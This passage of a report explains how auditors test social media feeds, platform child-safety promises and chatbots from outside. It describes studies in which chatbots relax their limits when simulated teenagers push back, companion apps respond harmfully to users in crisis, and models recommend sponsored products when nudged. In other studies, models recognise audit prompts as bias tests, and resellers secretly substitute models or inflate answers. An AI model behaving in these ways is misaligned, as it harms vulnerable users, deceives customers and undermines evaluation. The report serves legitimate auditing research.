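| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 (not significant) |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) when all the questions about policy and current events were combined. Neither switching it on nor switching it off detectably changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party. The results compare people by the feed they were randomly assigned, whether or not they kept to it. About 85% reported that they did, so the effect on those who actually changed feeds may be slightly larger.

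A small sample can't explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect, since that experiment had about three times as many participants as the one that switched it on. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm's influence lasts because people who turn it off keep following the accounts it led them to follow. People who switched it on began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in those feeds was nine percentage points higher than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

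This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The researchers randomly assigned who switched feeds, but participants had chosen their original feed themselves. Those who started on the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and may also have differed in unmeasured ways. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on known characteristics, which makes it less likely, but still possible, that differences between the groups caused it. People who had to switch also dropped out slightly more often (22.7% against 20.9%), though the researchers' checks suggest that this did not account for the results.

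A test account has no opinions to change, and the auditor or a model decides whom it follows. Even a perfect record of what the account was shown would not reveal how the platform affects real users' opinions or their choices about whom to follow. Gauthier and colleagues point to a large experiment with Meta during the 2020 US election, in which switching off the algorithms of Facebook and Instagram substantially changed the political content people saw but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

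The X experiment also offers a rough check on test accounts, because several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of their chronological feeds and 17.1% of their algorithmic ones. More than a year later, Morosini and colleagues' test accounts received similar shares of right-leaning posts, 14.9% and 18.4%. But liberal posts made up about a third of both feeds for the real users and only about 6% for the test accounts. The two teams labelled posts differently, and the news had changed, but the comparison suggests that test accounts can correctly reveal the direction of an algorithm's effect even when they receive a very different mix of posts from real users.

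Experiments with real users have limits too. Even this sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably, although the effects seemed to come from Republicans and independents. The design also depended on X letting people choose between two feeds. Outsiders can sometimes run experiments without such an option. Another independent team used a browser extension to reorder posts in X's algorithmic feed, which affected how people felt about the opposing party.

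### More realistic accounts and donated data

Language models make test accounts less mechanical. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, GPT-4.1 read each video's description and transcript and decided whether the video suited the account's interests and opinions. On hand-labelled videos, it identified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time and the stance at least 90%. These figures measure how well the model understands videos, not how closely the accounts resemble people. Each of the 68 accounts watched every video that suited it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it, which few people do consistently.

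Morosini and colleagues let the model choose the reaction as well, and based their personas on census data and surveys of political attitudes. These data make the personas' traits realistic, but their clicks may not be. The estimate of Δ_π remains valid even if the clicks are unrealistic, but w_π is zero if no real user behaves like the model.

Data donation studies use records of real users' behaviour. The GDPR gives people the right to obtain the data a company holds on them, and Zannettou et al. (2024) used this right to collect the TikTok histories of 347 volunteers, with 9.2 million video views. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi et al., 2024) combined these histories with data from five test accounts that watched, skipped, liked and followed at fixed rates. It classed a recommendation as personalized if it was connected to something the user had done before,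 such as liking a video with the same hashtag. By this measure, 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos TikTok showed users were personalized.

The test accounts served as a baseline for judging the volunteers' feeds, but the volunteers' histories were still observational. Nobody randomized what the volunteers liked, and a shared hashtag may be a coincidence. The researchers also could not collect descriptions for about 800,000 of the 4.9 million videos, because those videos had been deleted or made private. Data donation is also expensive and intrusive, and people who agree to it may not be typical users.

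Donated data may be most useful for deciding how test accounts should behave. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected 16.7 million post views through a browser add-on and published the distribution of session lengths, so other auditors don't have to guess it. Auditors could also use the same records to estimate how often people like, follow or skip, which would give rough values for w_π. But only 739 active Twitter users contributed data, and the add-on didn't record what they did on their phones.

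## Do platforms keep their own safety rules?

Platforms publish rules about what they will remove or refuse to recommend, and they advertise features to protect children. In a compliance test, an auditor picks one of these rules or features, creates the situation it covers, and records whether the platform acts. For example, if a platform says that adults can't message teenagers they don't know, the auditor registers one account as an adult and another as a 14-year-old, then tries to send a message from the first to the second. Audits of political skew are different because hardly any law requires a feed to treat parties equally, so finding a skew does not show that the platform broke a rule.

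How much a single test proves depends on what the platform promised. If it promised that adults can't message teenagers, one delivered message is enough to show that the claim is false, without any statistics. A blocked message proves less, because a block that fails once in 20 attempts on average will still stop ten messages in a row about 60% of the time. Rules about harmful videos are harder to test. No platform can catch every such video, so finding one in a teenager's feed proves little, and the auditor has to estimate how often such videos appear.

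Platforms have made many safety promises that auditors could test. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (2025) covers 352 press releases and safety blog posts that YouTube, TikTok, Meta and Snapchat published between 2019 and 2024. It groups the risks that the companies claimed to address into seven problem areas and classifies the features they promised.

### Eighty-six features for children

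The Cybersafety Research Center, a joint initiative of New York University and Northeastern University, tested 86 child safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The tests ran from December 2025 to June 2026 and were supported by the nonprofit Heat Initiative, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?*. The researchers set up accounts for fictional children of various ages and for adults. Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* describes three scenarios: a child using the app normally, a teenager trying to get around a feature, and a malicious adult trying to bypass the protections on a teenager's account.

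In their summary for the Social Science Research Council, the researchers say they asked whether each feature works as described and whether a child can realistically use it. To pass, a feature also had to be on by default or easy to find, according to Northeastern University. Only 35 of the 86 features passed, and at least half failed on every platform. The Star's *Many child safety features on social apps don’t work, report finds* (2026) reports that Snapchat let adults send message requests to children they didn't know and that Instagram prompted teenage accounts to connect with unknown men.

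The researchers failed features that were missing or buried in the settings as well as those that were broken, so the 51 failures may include filters that work well for the few children who find them. Headlines saying that most of the features "don't work" leave out this distinction. The total also counts a feature that blocks messages from strangers the same as a much less important one, and it depends on how finely the auditors divide a company's promises into separate features.

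Duffy reports in *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working* that the companies largely disputed the findings, arguing that the features work as intended. The disagreement is partly about what counts as working. A company may intend a filter to help families who switch it on, while the researchers asked whether it would protect a child who had never heard of it. Saying that a feature works as intended is a much weaker defence where the company promised that something could not happen and a test account showed that it could.

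For these clear-cut promises, a control group would add little. Repeating the test on different accounts matters more, because platforms often introduce features gradually, and a feature missing from one account may be present on another. It also helps to have other people verify the results, as happened with an earlier test of Instagram. In March 2025, Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineer, assessed the app's safety tools for teenagers. According to Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, a team from the same two universities then worked with him over the summer to verify his results. The evaluation covered 47 of the 53 tools that Meta listed.

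### Six accounts on TikTok

Testing a feed is harder. In December 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group formerly called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, published *The Looks Trap*. The report is about "looksmaxxing", an online trend in which young men try to change their appearance drastically, sometimes with extreme diets or unregulated drugs. Researchers registered six TikTok accounts as 13-year-old boys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland. They paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building, and recorded what the For You feed showed over two hours of scrolling.

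According to *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, the Center for Countering Digital Harm's campaign page for the report, one account received harmful looksmaxxing content within eight minutes and another received suicide or self-harm content within five. In the second hour, one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's own rules. Faisal (2026), in *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos to Fake 13-Year-Old Accounts Within Minutes*, adds that the accounts received 6,781 posts in total. All but one account saw at least one post about suicide or self-harm, and three entered what the researchers called a rabbit hole of such content.

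A count of minutes like this is hard to interpret. It records only the fastest account's time, so it tends to fall as auditors add accounts, even if the feed stays the same. It also depends on scrolling speed. If each account scrolled for two hours, it saw a new post about every six seconds, and someone who watched each video for 30 seconds would have taken longer to reach the same video.

The share of rule-breaking posts is more informative, although it depends on how the campaign group interprets TikTok's rules. In a document published by California's attorney general, TikTok distinguishes between removing a post and making it ineligible for recommendation, so a video may be allowed on the platform but not in the For You feed. The auditors could make the share harder to dispute by having a second team label a sample of the posts without seeing the first team's labels.

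The report's most striking number is a 19-fold rise in recommendations about suicide and self-harm. Faisal says the rise occurred between the first hour and the second, and attributes it to the algorithm. But according to the campaign page, it came after researchers "simulated worsening body anxiety". If the accounts began behaving differently at about the same time, comparing the two hours can't separate TikTok's own escalation from its response to the new behaviour. Either would concern a parent, but they would need different remedies.

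TikTok objected that the experiment did not reflect how real teenagers use the app and that six accounts can't represent every teenager's experience. It also pointed to the safety features in teen accounts and the keyword filters available to parents. The first two objections are good reasons not to use the experiment to estimate how often rabbit holes occur. Even if the six accounts were a random sample of boys who behave this way, finding rabbit holes in three of them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 88%. But neither objection refutes the narrower finding that TikTok recommended such posts to accounts it had registered as belonging to 13-year-olds. The safety features don't refute it either, unless the test accounts lacked them.

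### Which control arm would help

*The Looks Trap* also can't show whether the accounts' age made any difference, because all six gave the same age. Several additions would let the same experiment answer more questions:

| Question | What to add |
|---|---|
| Does TikTok treat these accounts differently because of their age? | Accounts that behave identically but have a randomly assigned adult birth date |
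| Do the pauses and likes bring on the harmful posts? | Accounts of the same age that scroll at the same pace without reacting |
| Did the change in behaviour cause the 19-fold rise? | Accounts chosen at random to keep their earlier behaviour |
| How often do real teenagers see such posts? | Many more accounts, weighted to match how teenagers behave, or donated data |

Adding a comparison group of adult accounts would be cheap. If six of 12 accounts were randomly given an adult birth date, there would be 924 possible assignments. If every adult account then saw a larger share of rule-breaking posts than every teenage account, the one-sided p-value would be about 0.001. Giving three of the original six accounts an adult birth date would save money, but with only 20 possible assignments, the p-value could not fall below 0.05.

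A comparison with adult accounts would show whether TikTok's protections for minors have any effect. In *The Looks Trap*, a quarter of the posts shown to the teenage accounts broke the rules. If the figure for adults were 40%, the protections would be working, though not nearly well enough. If it were also a quarter, they would apparently be doing nothing for boys who behave like this. The results from the six accounts fit either possibility. Solarova and colleagues did include adult accounts in their study of TikTok's advertising, but only one for each interest.

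For its previous TikTok test, *Deadly by Design* (2022), the Center for Countering Digital Hate opened eight new accounts with an age of 13 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Researchers paused on and liked videos about body image and mental health, and TikTok recommended suicide content within 2.6 minutes. According to Good Morning America, half of the accounts had usernames containing "loseweight", so it is possible to compare accounts by name. But even if the researchers had randomly chosen which of two accounts in each country got such a name, four pairs would have been too few to give a statistically significant result.

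### Advertisements that never run

Auditors can control a compliance test more tightly when they write the content themselves. To test a platform's advertising rules, they open an advertiser account, submit an ad that clearly breaks a published rule, and schedule it for a later date. They record whether the platform approves the ad, then delete it before anyone sees it. This method avoids the noise of a personalized feed and leaves little dispute about whether the content breaks the rule.

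The campaign group Global Witness has run many of these tests. In April 2024, it and the digital rights organization Access Now submitted 48 ads to YouTube in English, Hindi and Telugu, all containing false claims about India's election. YouTube approved all 48. In October 2024, Global Witness submitted eight ads with election falsehoods or threats to platforms in the United States. TikTok, which bans political advertising, approved four of them, and Facebook approved one. YouTube also approved four, but would not publish any without further identification from the advertiser.

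In response to the Indian test, Google said that an ad can pass an initial check and still be blocked later, and that the auditors had deleted their ads before its routine enforcement reviews could take place. TikTok likewise said that it had approved the four American ads by mistake at the first stage of review and that none had run. The test can show only that the first check failed, because an auditor who withdraws an ad to protect the public also removes it from every later check. A company that relies on later checks could show how well they work by publishing how many rule-breaking ads they catch and how many people have seen each ad by then.

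The tests are also weak evidence of which platform is worst. If TikTok's and Facebook's checks were equally good and five of the 16 decisions were approvals, chance alone would give TikTok at least four of the five about one time in seven. That calculation assumes the decisions were independent, but a reviewer who becomes suspicious of an account after its first ad may reject all the rest.

A platform that rejects all eight false ads about an election may have detected the falsehoods, or it may be rejecting every ad that mentions voting. Submitting accurate ads about the election as a control arm would distinguish the two. The auditor could also test whether the checks are weaker in Hindi than in English by writing each ad in both languages and randomly choosing which advertiser account submits which version.

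Chatbots also have safety rules. *Help Protect Kids Online*, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes how the group that produced *The Looks Trap* tested chatbots' responses to young users asking for dangerous information.

### Decoys in court

Public authorities use compliance tests as evidence and sometimes run their own. In December 2023, New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta after investigators set up decoy accounts on Facebook and Instagram for fictional children aged 14 or younger. The state said that the accounts received sexual material and that adults contacted them. In March 2026, a jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law and set civil penalties of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal. The court left a separate public nuisance claim for a judge to decide.

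Evidence from decoy accounts suits a consumer protection case because the state has to show that a company misled the public. If a company says its service protects children and a decoy account shows otherwise, the statement is in doubt no matter how unusual the account was. But the state needs evidence about real users to support a large penalty. New Mexico's law allows up to $5,000 per violation, so the $375 million penalty implies at least 75,000 violations, far more than a handful of decoys could have documented.

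In Europe, a regulator can get such evidence without first winning a lawsuit. In February 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design, including its personalized feed, breached the law. This finding is an accusation, and TikTok can examine the Commission's file and reply before any final decision. In such cases, the Commission can use test accounts and can also demand internal data and documents, including the results of a platform's own experiments.

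### An experiment that outsiders could hardly have found

According to a sealed document first reported by Bloomberg, TikTok deliberately withheld a safety change from 10% of its American users, about 15 million people, to measure the effect on engagement (Stanciuc, 2026, *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*). No compliance test had revealed this. The group reportedly included a teenager who died by suicide, though that alone doesn't show that the missing change contributed to the death. Senators demanded an explanation (Bell, 2026, *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment*).

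A further allegation, which emerged from a New York lawsuit in October 2026, is that TikTok gave some children and teenagers safety features that did nothing, as part of experiments on engagement and advertising revenue (Tech Times UK, *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests*, 2026). TikTok disputes the allegations.

An outsider would have struggled to detect either experiment. If an auditor had opened six American accounts while TikTok was withholding the safety change, and TikTok had assigned new accounts to the group without the change at the same 10% rate, there would have been a 53% chance that none of the six were in that group. With 40 accounts, about four would have been in it, but the auditor would have seen only that a few feeds looked worse, which could also happen through ordinary noise. If the change reduced the share of harmful posts by ten percentage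 points, withholding it from a tenth of accounts would have raised the average share by one point.

A button that does nothing is a little easier to detect. The auditor could press it on a randomly chosen half of the accounts and compare their feeds with the rest. But if the button did nothing on one account in five, the average effect would be only a fifth smaller, and the auditor would probably conclude that the feature works, but weakly. To find the dummy buttons, the auditor would have to test each account repeatedly, with the button pressed at some times and not at others. Even then, the auditor couldn't tell from outside whether a button was a deliberate dummy or had failed because of a software fault.

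## How are chatbots and AI models tested from outside?

Unlike a feed, which selects posts that other people wrote, a chatbot writes a new answer each time. An auditor can still run a paired test, using two prompts that differ only in a detail such as an applicant's name. Prompts cost much less than test accounts that have to browse for weeks, so an audit can include tens of thousands of pairs. But a chatbot's answers to the same question may vary, and they may depend on small changes in wording or on earlier conversations. They may also differ between the consumer app and the programming interface (API) that developers use.

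### Separating the signal from the rest

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much answers vary by asking 117 shopping questions written by real users three times each on ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search, which often shows an AI Overview above its results. On average, two ChatGPT answers to the same question had 18% of their products in common, compared with 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the comparison counts "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Still, if an auditor asks for a phone once as a man and once as a woman and gets two different phones, the difference may well be noise. Asking each version many times, in a new conversation each time, shows how much answers vary by chance and lets the auditor compare averages.

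Repetition doesn't help with wording. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot to accept or reject applicants with two kinds of name, and the gap between them depends on how the question is phrased. The auditor draws K wordings at random from a large set of paraphrases and collects R answers per wording for each kind of name. The standard error of the average gap is then:

√(τ²/K + 2σ²/(KR))

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true gap across wordings, and σ is the standard deviation of a single answer. If the chatbot accepts about 20% of applicants, σ is 40 percentage points. If τ is 2 points, 10,000 answers per kind of name give a standard error of 2.1 points when they all use one wording, and 0.7 points when they are spread over 20 wordings. Each wording has to be used with both kinds of name, because otherwise a phrase that makes the chatbot stricter could look like discrimination.

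Memory creates a different problem because ChatGPT stores details such as a user's preferences and recurring tasks and uses them in later conversations, as *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues avoided this by starting every request in a new browser profile without logging in, but this removes personalization. To measure personalization, an auditor could mention a randomly chosen age in one conversation on each test account and ask an unrelated question in a later one. The experimental unit would be the account, since all its later conversations use the same memory.

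Auditors like the API because it lets them choose the model and its settings, but its answers can differ from the app's. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same question to ChatGPT's app and API less than a second apart, the two answers shared only 12% of the websites they cited. Repeated requests shared 26% within the app and 38% within the API, so the difference between app and API is larger than the variation between repeated requests. The app didn't show which model it was using, so part of the difference may come from the models.

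*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API than through their chatbot interfaces. Changing the API's settings did not reliably close the gap. The difference can be much larger for safety. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), the ChatGPT-4o app referred users to help 40 times as often as the API did. Auditors can't simply correct for these differences, because *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of health answers, found that several of the differences between app and API changed direction from one GPT version to the next.

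### A résumé audit, step by step

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the résumé experiment to 14 language models. They took about 6,000 entry-level job postings in the United States and created four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name, both drawn at random from lists. The researchers gave each model one application at a time and instructed it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. A model that keeps no record of earlier requests can judge both applications in a pair, whereas an employer might notice that they are identical except for the names.

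Only the pairs in which a model gave two different answers reveal anything about a gap. For GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, there were 1,396 such pairs out of 24,024. It accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 of them and only the Black-named one in 443, so the gap is:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs would split about evenly. McNemar's test shows that chance would almost never produce a split as uneven as 953 to 443.

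None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of these results are no longer significant after correction for multiple testing. The newest OpenAI model in the study, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

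Gao, Jiang and Yan describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but their older generation includes only one model. Their margins of error also account for chance in which job postings were selected, but not in which names were, so a few unusual names could affect the results more than the margins suggest.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found even less evidence of bias. The researchers sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests covered hiring, lending and medical triage, with 12 profiles in each area under 40 names. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In hiring, the models shortlisted applicants with Black names 0.2 percentage points less often than those with White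 names (95% confidence interval from 0.5 less to 0.2 more) and rated them 0.05 points higher. To check that the audit could detect bias, the researchers added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. They estimated the large ones almost exactly but could not distinguish the smallest from zero.

#### Why earlier results conflict

Earlier audits of language models summarized in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reached conflicting conclusions. One found that Black women received the worst advice across 42 prompt templates, another that hiring emails favoured White over Hispanic applicants, and a third that hiring and salary recommendations favoured White women's names across 750,000 prompts. The results probably conflict partly because the audits tested different models. A result from 2023 is weak evidence about a model from 2026.

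The format of the question may also matter. In an earlier study of charitable aid, Lukk found that the same models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran designed their audit to look for this reversal and did not find it in hiring, lending or triage. However, they allowed ties in the rankings, while Lukk did not, and forcing the models to choose an order may have produced part of the effect Lukk found.

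An obvious test can also be uninformative. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four candidates who differed only in race, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The ties don't prove that the models had a hidden preference, because they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby. When the candidates varied in quality, the ties disappeared and only 2% of the answers mentioned a test.

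Auditors can also introduce errors. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking, roughly as much as the largest effect of any demographic group, so an audit that always lists one group first could mistake position for bias. Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake when they reworded the instructions for a subset of applications and Black names appeared to lose 0.32 points. In that subset, the Black names happened to be on weaker applications, and comparing the same applications reduced the difference to 0.01.

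A model that makes the same decisions for everyone may still describe people differently. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, analysed nearly one million résumé summaries by four models. The facts stayed largely the same whatever name was on the résumé, but the evaluative language varied slightly, mostly at the extremes. An audit of yes-or-no answers would miss this variation, which could matter to a recruiter who reads only the summary.

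None of these studies tested a commercial hiring product. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software many large companies use, must face claims of discrimination. Tests of a bare language model with a researcher's instructions cannot show how that software treats applicants.

### Teenagers and users in distress

Auditors test how chatbots respond to vulnerable people by having one language model play the user and another grade the conversation. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this method for 32,555 conversations between simulated teenagers and 18 chatbots, based on 106 scenarios that clinicians wrote. They ran each conversation up to a decisive point, such as the chatbot refusing a request, and then copied it. In one copy the teenager accepted the refusal, and in another the teenager pushed back. The copies form an unusually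 close paired test because everything before that reply was identical.

When the teenager pushed back, the failure rate for limits on mental health diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, and over 80% of the chatbots got worse. The comparison includes only conversations in which the chatbot had set a limit, so chatbots that rarely refuse contribute little to it.

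Mock and colleagues also ran the conversations with and without a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. The prompt stated the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence. It lowered the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, and failures involving emotional dependence from 54% to 15%. Even with the prompt, chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. Since the prompt combined the user's age with safety instructions, the experiment doesn't show how much stating the age alone would help.

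While Mock and colleagues worked through APIs, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested the public versions of six AI companion products, including Character.AI and Replika, in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. The researchers, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research organization FAR.AI, created six personas ranging from teenagers to an elderly widow. They tested each persona at two stages, first with suicidal thoughts and then with the beginnings of a suicide plan, and held ten conversations per stage with every product. A language model marked harmful behaviour in the replies, such as validating harmful beliefs or discouraging contact with other people.

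| Product | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Products that recognized a crisis did not always respond safely. Grok recognized the risk in 85% of conversations but still ranked among the most harmful products. Liao and colleagues found that recognizing the crisis made no difference to how safely the companion apps behaved. Harmful behaviour did vary with the stage of the crisis. Replika averaged 6 instances per conversation when the persona had suicidal thoughts and 18 when the persona was planning suicide.

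The grades are the weakest part of this study. GPT-5.4 assigned them using definitions of harmful behaviour that six experts had reviewed, but the reported validation did not compare its labels with human ones. GPT-5.4 may also grade GPT-5.5 leniently because both are OpenAI models. That could affect the order of the safer products, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between 10% and 92.5%.

### Recommendations that someone has paid for

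Chatbots now carry advertising, which gives their operators a reason to steer users. In August 2026, OpenAI extended ads in ChatGPT to 31 European markets. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine the same month.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment in which Wu and colleagues gently nudged 23 models to favour a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the models recommended the sponsored flight. In follow-up tests, the most effective instruction users could add reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

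*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a randomized experiment on how steering affects people's product choices. The researchers randomly designated one in five products as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time. With a search page that promoted sponsored products, participants chose one 22.4% of the time. With a chatbot that merely listed sponsored products first, the figure was 26.8%, not significantly higher. When the chatbot tried to persuade them, it rose to 61.2%.

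In both experiments the researchers introduced the steering themselves, so neither shows whether a deployed chatbot favours its advertisers. To find out, an auditor could adapt the approach of ad-delivery audits and buy ads for a randomly chosen half of a set of similar products. If the chatbot's own answers then recommended those products more often than the others, the ads would be the likely cause. How the chatbot phrases its advice may also matter. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT expressed a personal preference in 79% of answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews.

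### Which model is answering?

An auditor who reaches a model through a reseller can't be sure it's the right one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 187 academic papers that had used "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Of the 24 models they examined from three of these services, 11 failed an identity test. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% correctly through Google's own API but about 37% through the resellers.

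Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the problem into a statistical test. P is the distribution of answers from a trusted copy of the model, and Q is the distribution from the API under test. The null hypothesis is that the two are the same for every prompt x in the test:

P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

The auditor collects answers from both and measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the average similarity S within each source with the average similarity between them:

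MMD = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 × S(P, Q)

Suppose two answers from the same source, whether P or Q, match at 12 positions on average, but an answer from P and one from Q match at only 9. The MMD is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the sources were identical, it would be zero on average. A permutation test that shuffles the answers between the two sources gives the p-value.

With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77% against changes such as watermarking and storing the model's weights at lower precision to save money. In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from Meta's published weights. A later alternative, the rank-based uniformity test, needs only one answer per prompt from the API. But *DiFR* (2025) explains that this test typically compares that answer with 100 from a local copy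 of the model and uses the copy's internal probabilities, so it can't be used on closed models.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, developed a cheaper test that also works for closed models. They ask a model 50 times each to make five simple choices, such as picking a number or a colour. Models have different habits in such choices, so a chi-squared test can compare the answers to each question with 1,000 stored answers from the official API. This gives five p-values, which the auditor combines as follows:

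T = ⅕ × Σ tan(π(½ − pⱼ))

A single question with a tiny p-value adds so much to T that it can make the combined p-value small, even when the other p-values are near ½ and add almost nothing. For example, if one question gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, T is about 64 and the combined p-value is about 0.005.

The 250 requests cost less than five US cents for each of the four models that Miao and colleagues studied most closely, and the test was correct over 99.5% of the time. That figure is weak evidence about false alarms, because 15 of every 16 cases were substitutions. The test could wrongly reject 5% of honest services and still be correct 99.7% of the time.

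Rejecting the null hypothesis means that the two sources answer the test prompts differently. The cause could be a cheaper model, a hidden system prompt, a search tool or a changed setting. Miao and colleagues found that even minor configuration changes led to rejection for some models. A service that passes may still differ on other prompts or switch models the next day.

Auditors can use similar tests to detect drift (changes in a model over time) by comparing an API's answers with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts on which a model gives two possible next tokens nearly equal probability, because even a tiny change in the model can alter which is more likely. Monitoring these prompts cost a thirtieth as much as the next best black-box method. The prompts may stop working after an update, though, so *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint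 Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one fixed set for all models. Running such a check during a long audit would show whether the model changed partway through.

### An audit of token bills

Even a provider that serves the right model can overcharge. Customers usually pay per token, so a provider can earn more by secretly instructing the model to give longer answers. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried five ways of doing this on four open-weight models. Each made answers at least ten times as long on average, with little loss of accuracy.

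A customer can't tell whether an answer is suspiciously long without knowing how long it should have been. But the researchers noticed that once one instruction to elaborate has taken effect, a second adds little. They therefore send each of 20 multiple-choice questions twice, once unchanged and once with a request for step-by-step reasoning. Each request uses one of two equivalent wordings, so that the result doesn't depend on a particular phrase.

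If the original answer has L₀ tokens and the answer with the extra request has L₁, the relative increase is (L₁ − L₀)/(L₀ + 1). A question scores 0 if the increase is more than 60%, 1 if the answer grows by less than that, and 2 if it doesn't grow at all. The auditor flags the service if the three highest scores total at least 3. Each question scores at most 2, so a single odd answer can't cause a flag.

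In tests with the four models, the audit wrongly flagged an honest service 0.02% of the time. The rate rose to 1.8% when the service used the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and to 7.3% for one of the models. A dishonest provider may inflate only some of its answers. The audit detected the inflation 85% of the time, averaged over all possible proportions of inflated answers, from none to all.

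Chen, Zhang and colleagues then audited 15 commercial services that offered GPT models and flagged seven, six of which scored exactly three, the minimum for a flag. All seven advertised GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini or GPT-5.6 Luna, while the four services that advertised the older GPT-4o mini scored zero. Newer models may respond less to a request for step-by-step reasoning, even when the provider is honest. If a model's answer grew by less than 60% on just one question in ten, the audit would flag an honest service about a third of the time. Running the same test on OpenAI's own API would help show whether newer models do respond less. The researchers say that a flag doesn't prove deliberate inflation.

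### Agents, tools and long histories

Most of these tests end after one answer, and even the persona tests stop after about 20 exchanges. In the résumé audits, researchers asked for a single word or number and turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where possible. These tests reveal little about agents, which use tools and carry out tasks over many steps.

Vohra and Ravikiran had models submit hiring decisions through a software function instead of as text, a small step toward auditing actions. The gap between groups was 1.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 4.2, which is too wide to rule out most of the gaps that Gao, Jiang and Yan reported. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tests whether agents discriminate when they act, and its pilot recovered a disparity that the researchers had planted. But its medical cases required a yes-or-no decision on whether to escalate,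 and a clinician who reviewed them objected that triage assigns patients a priority and does not reject them. An audit of actions has to offer the same choices as the real task, or it measures behaviour that would never occur in practice.

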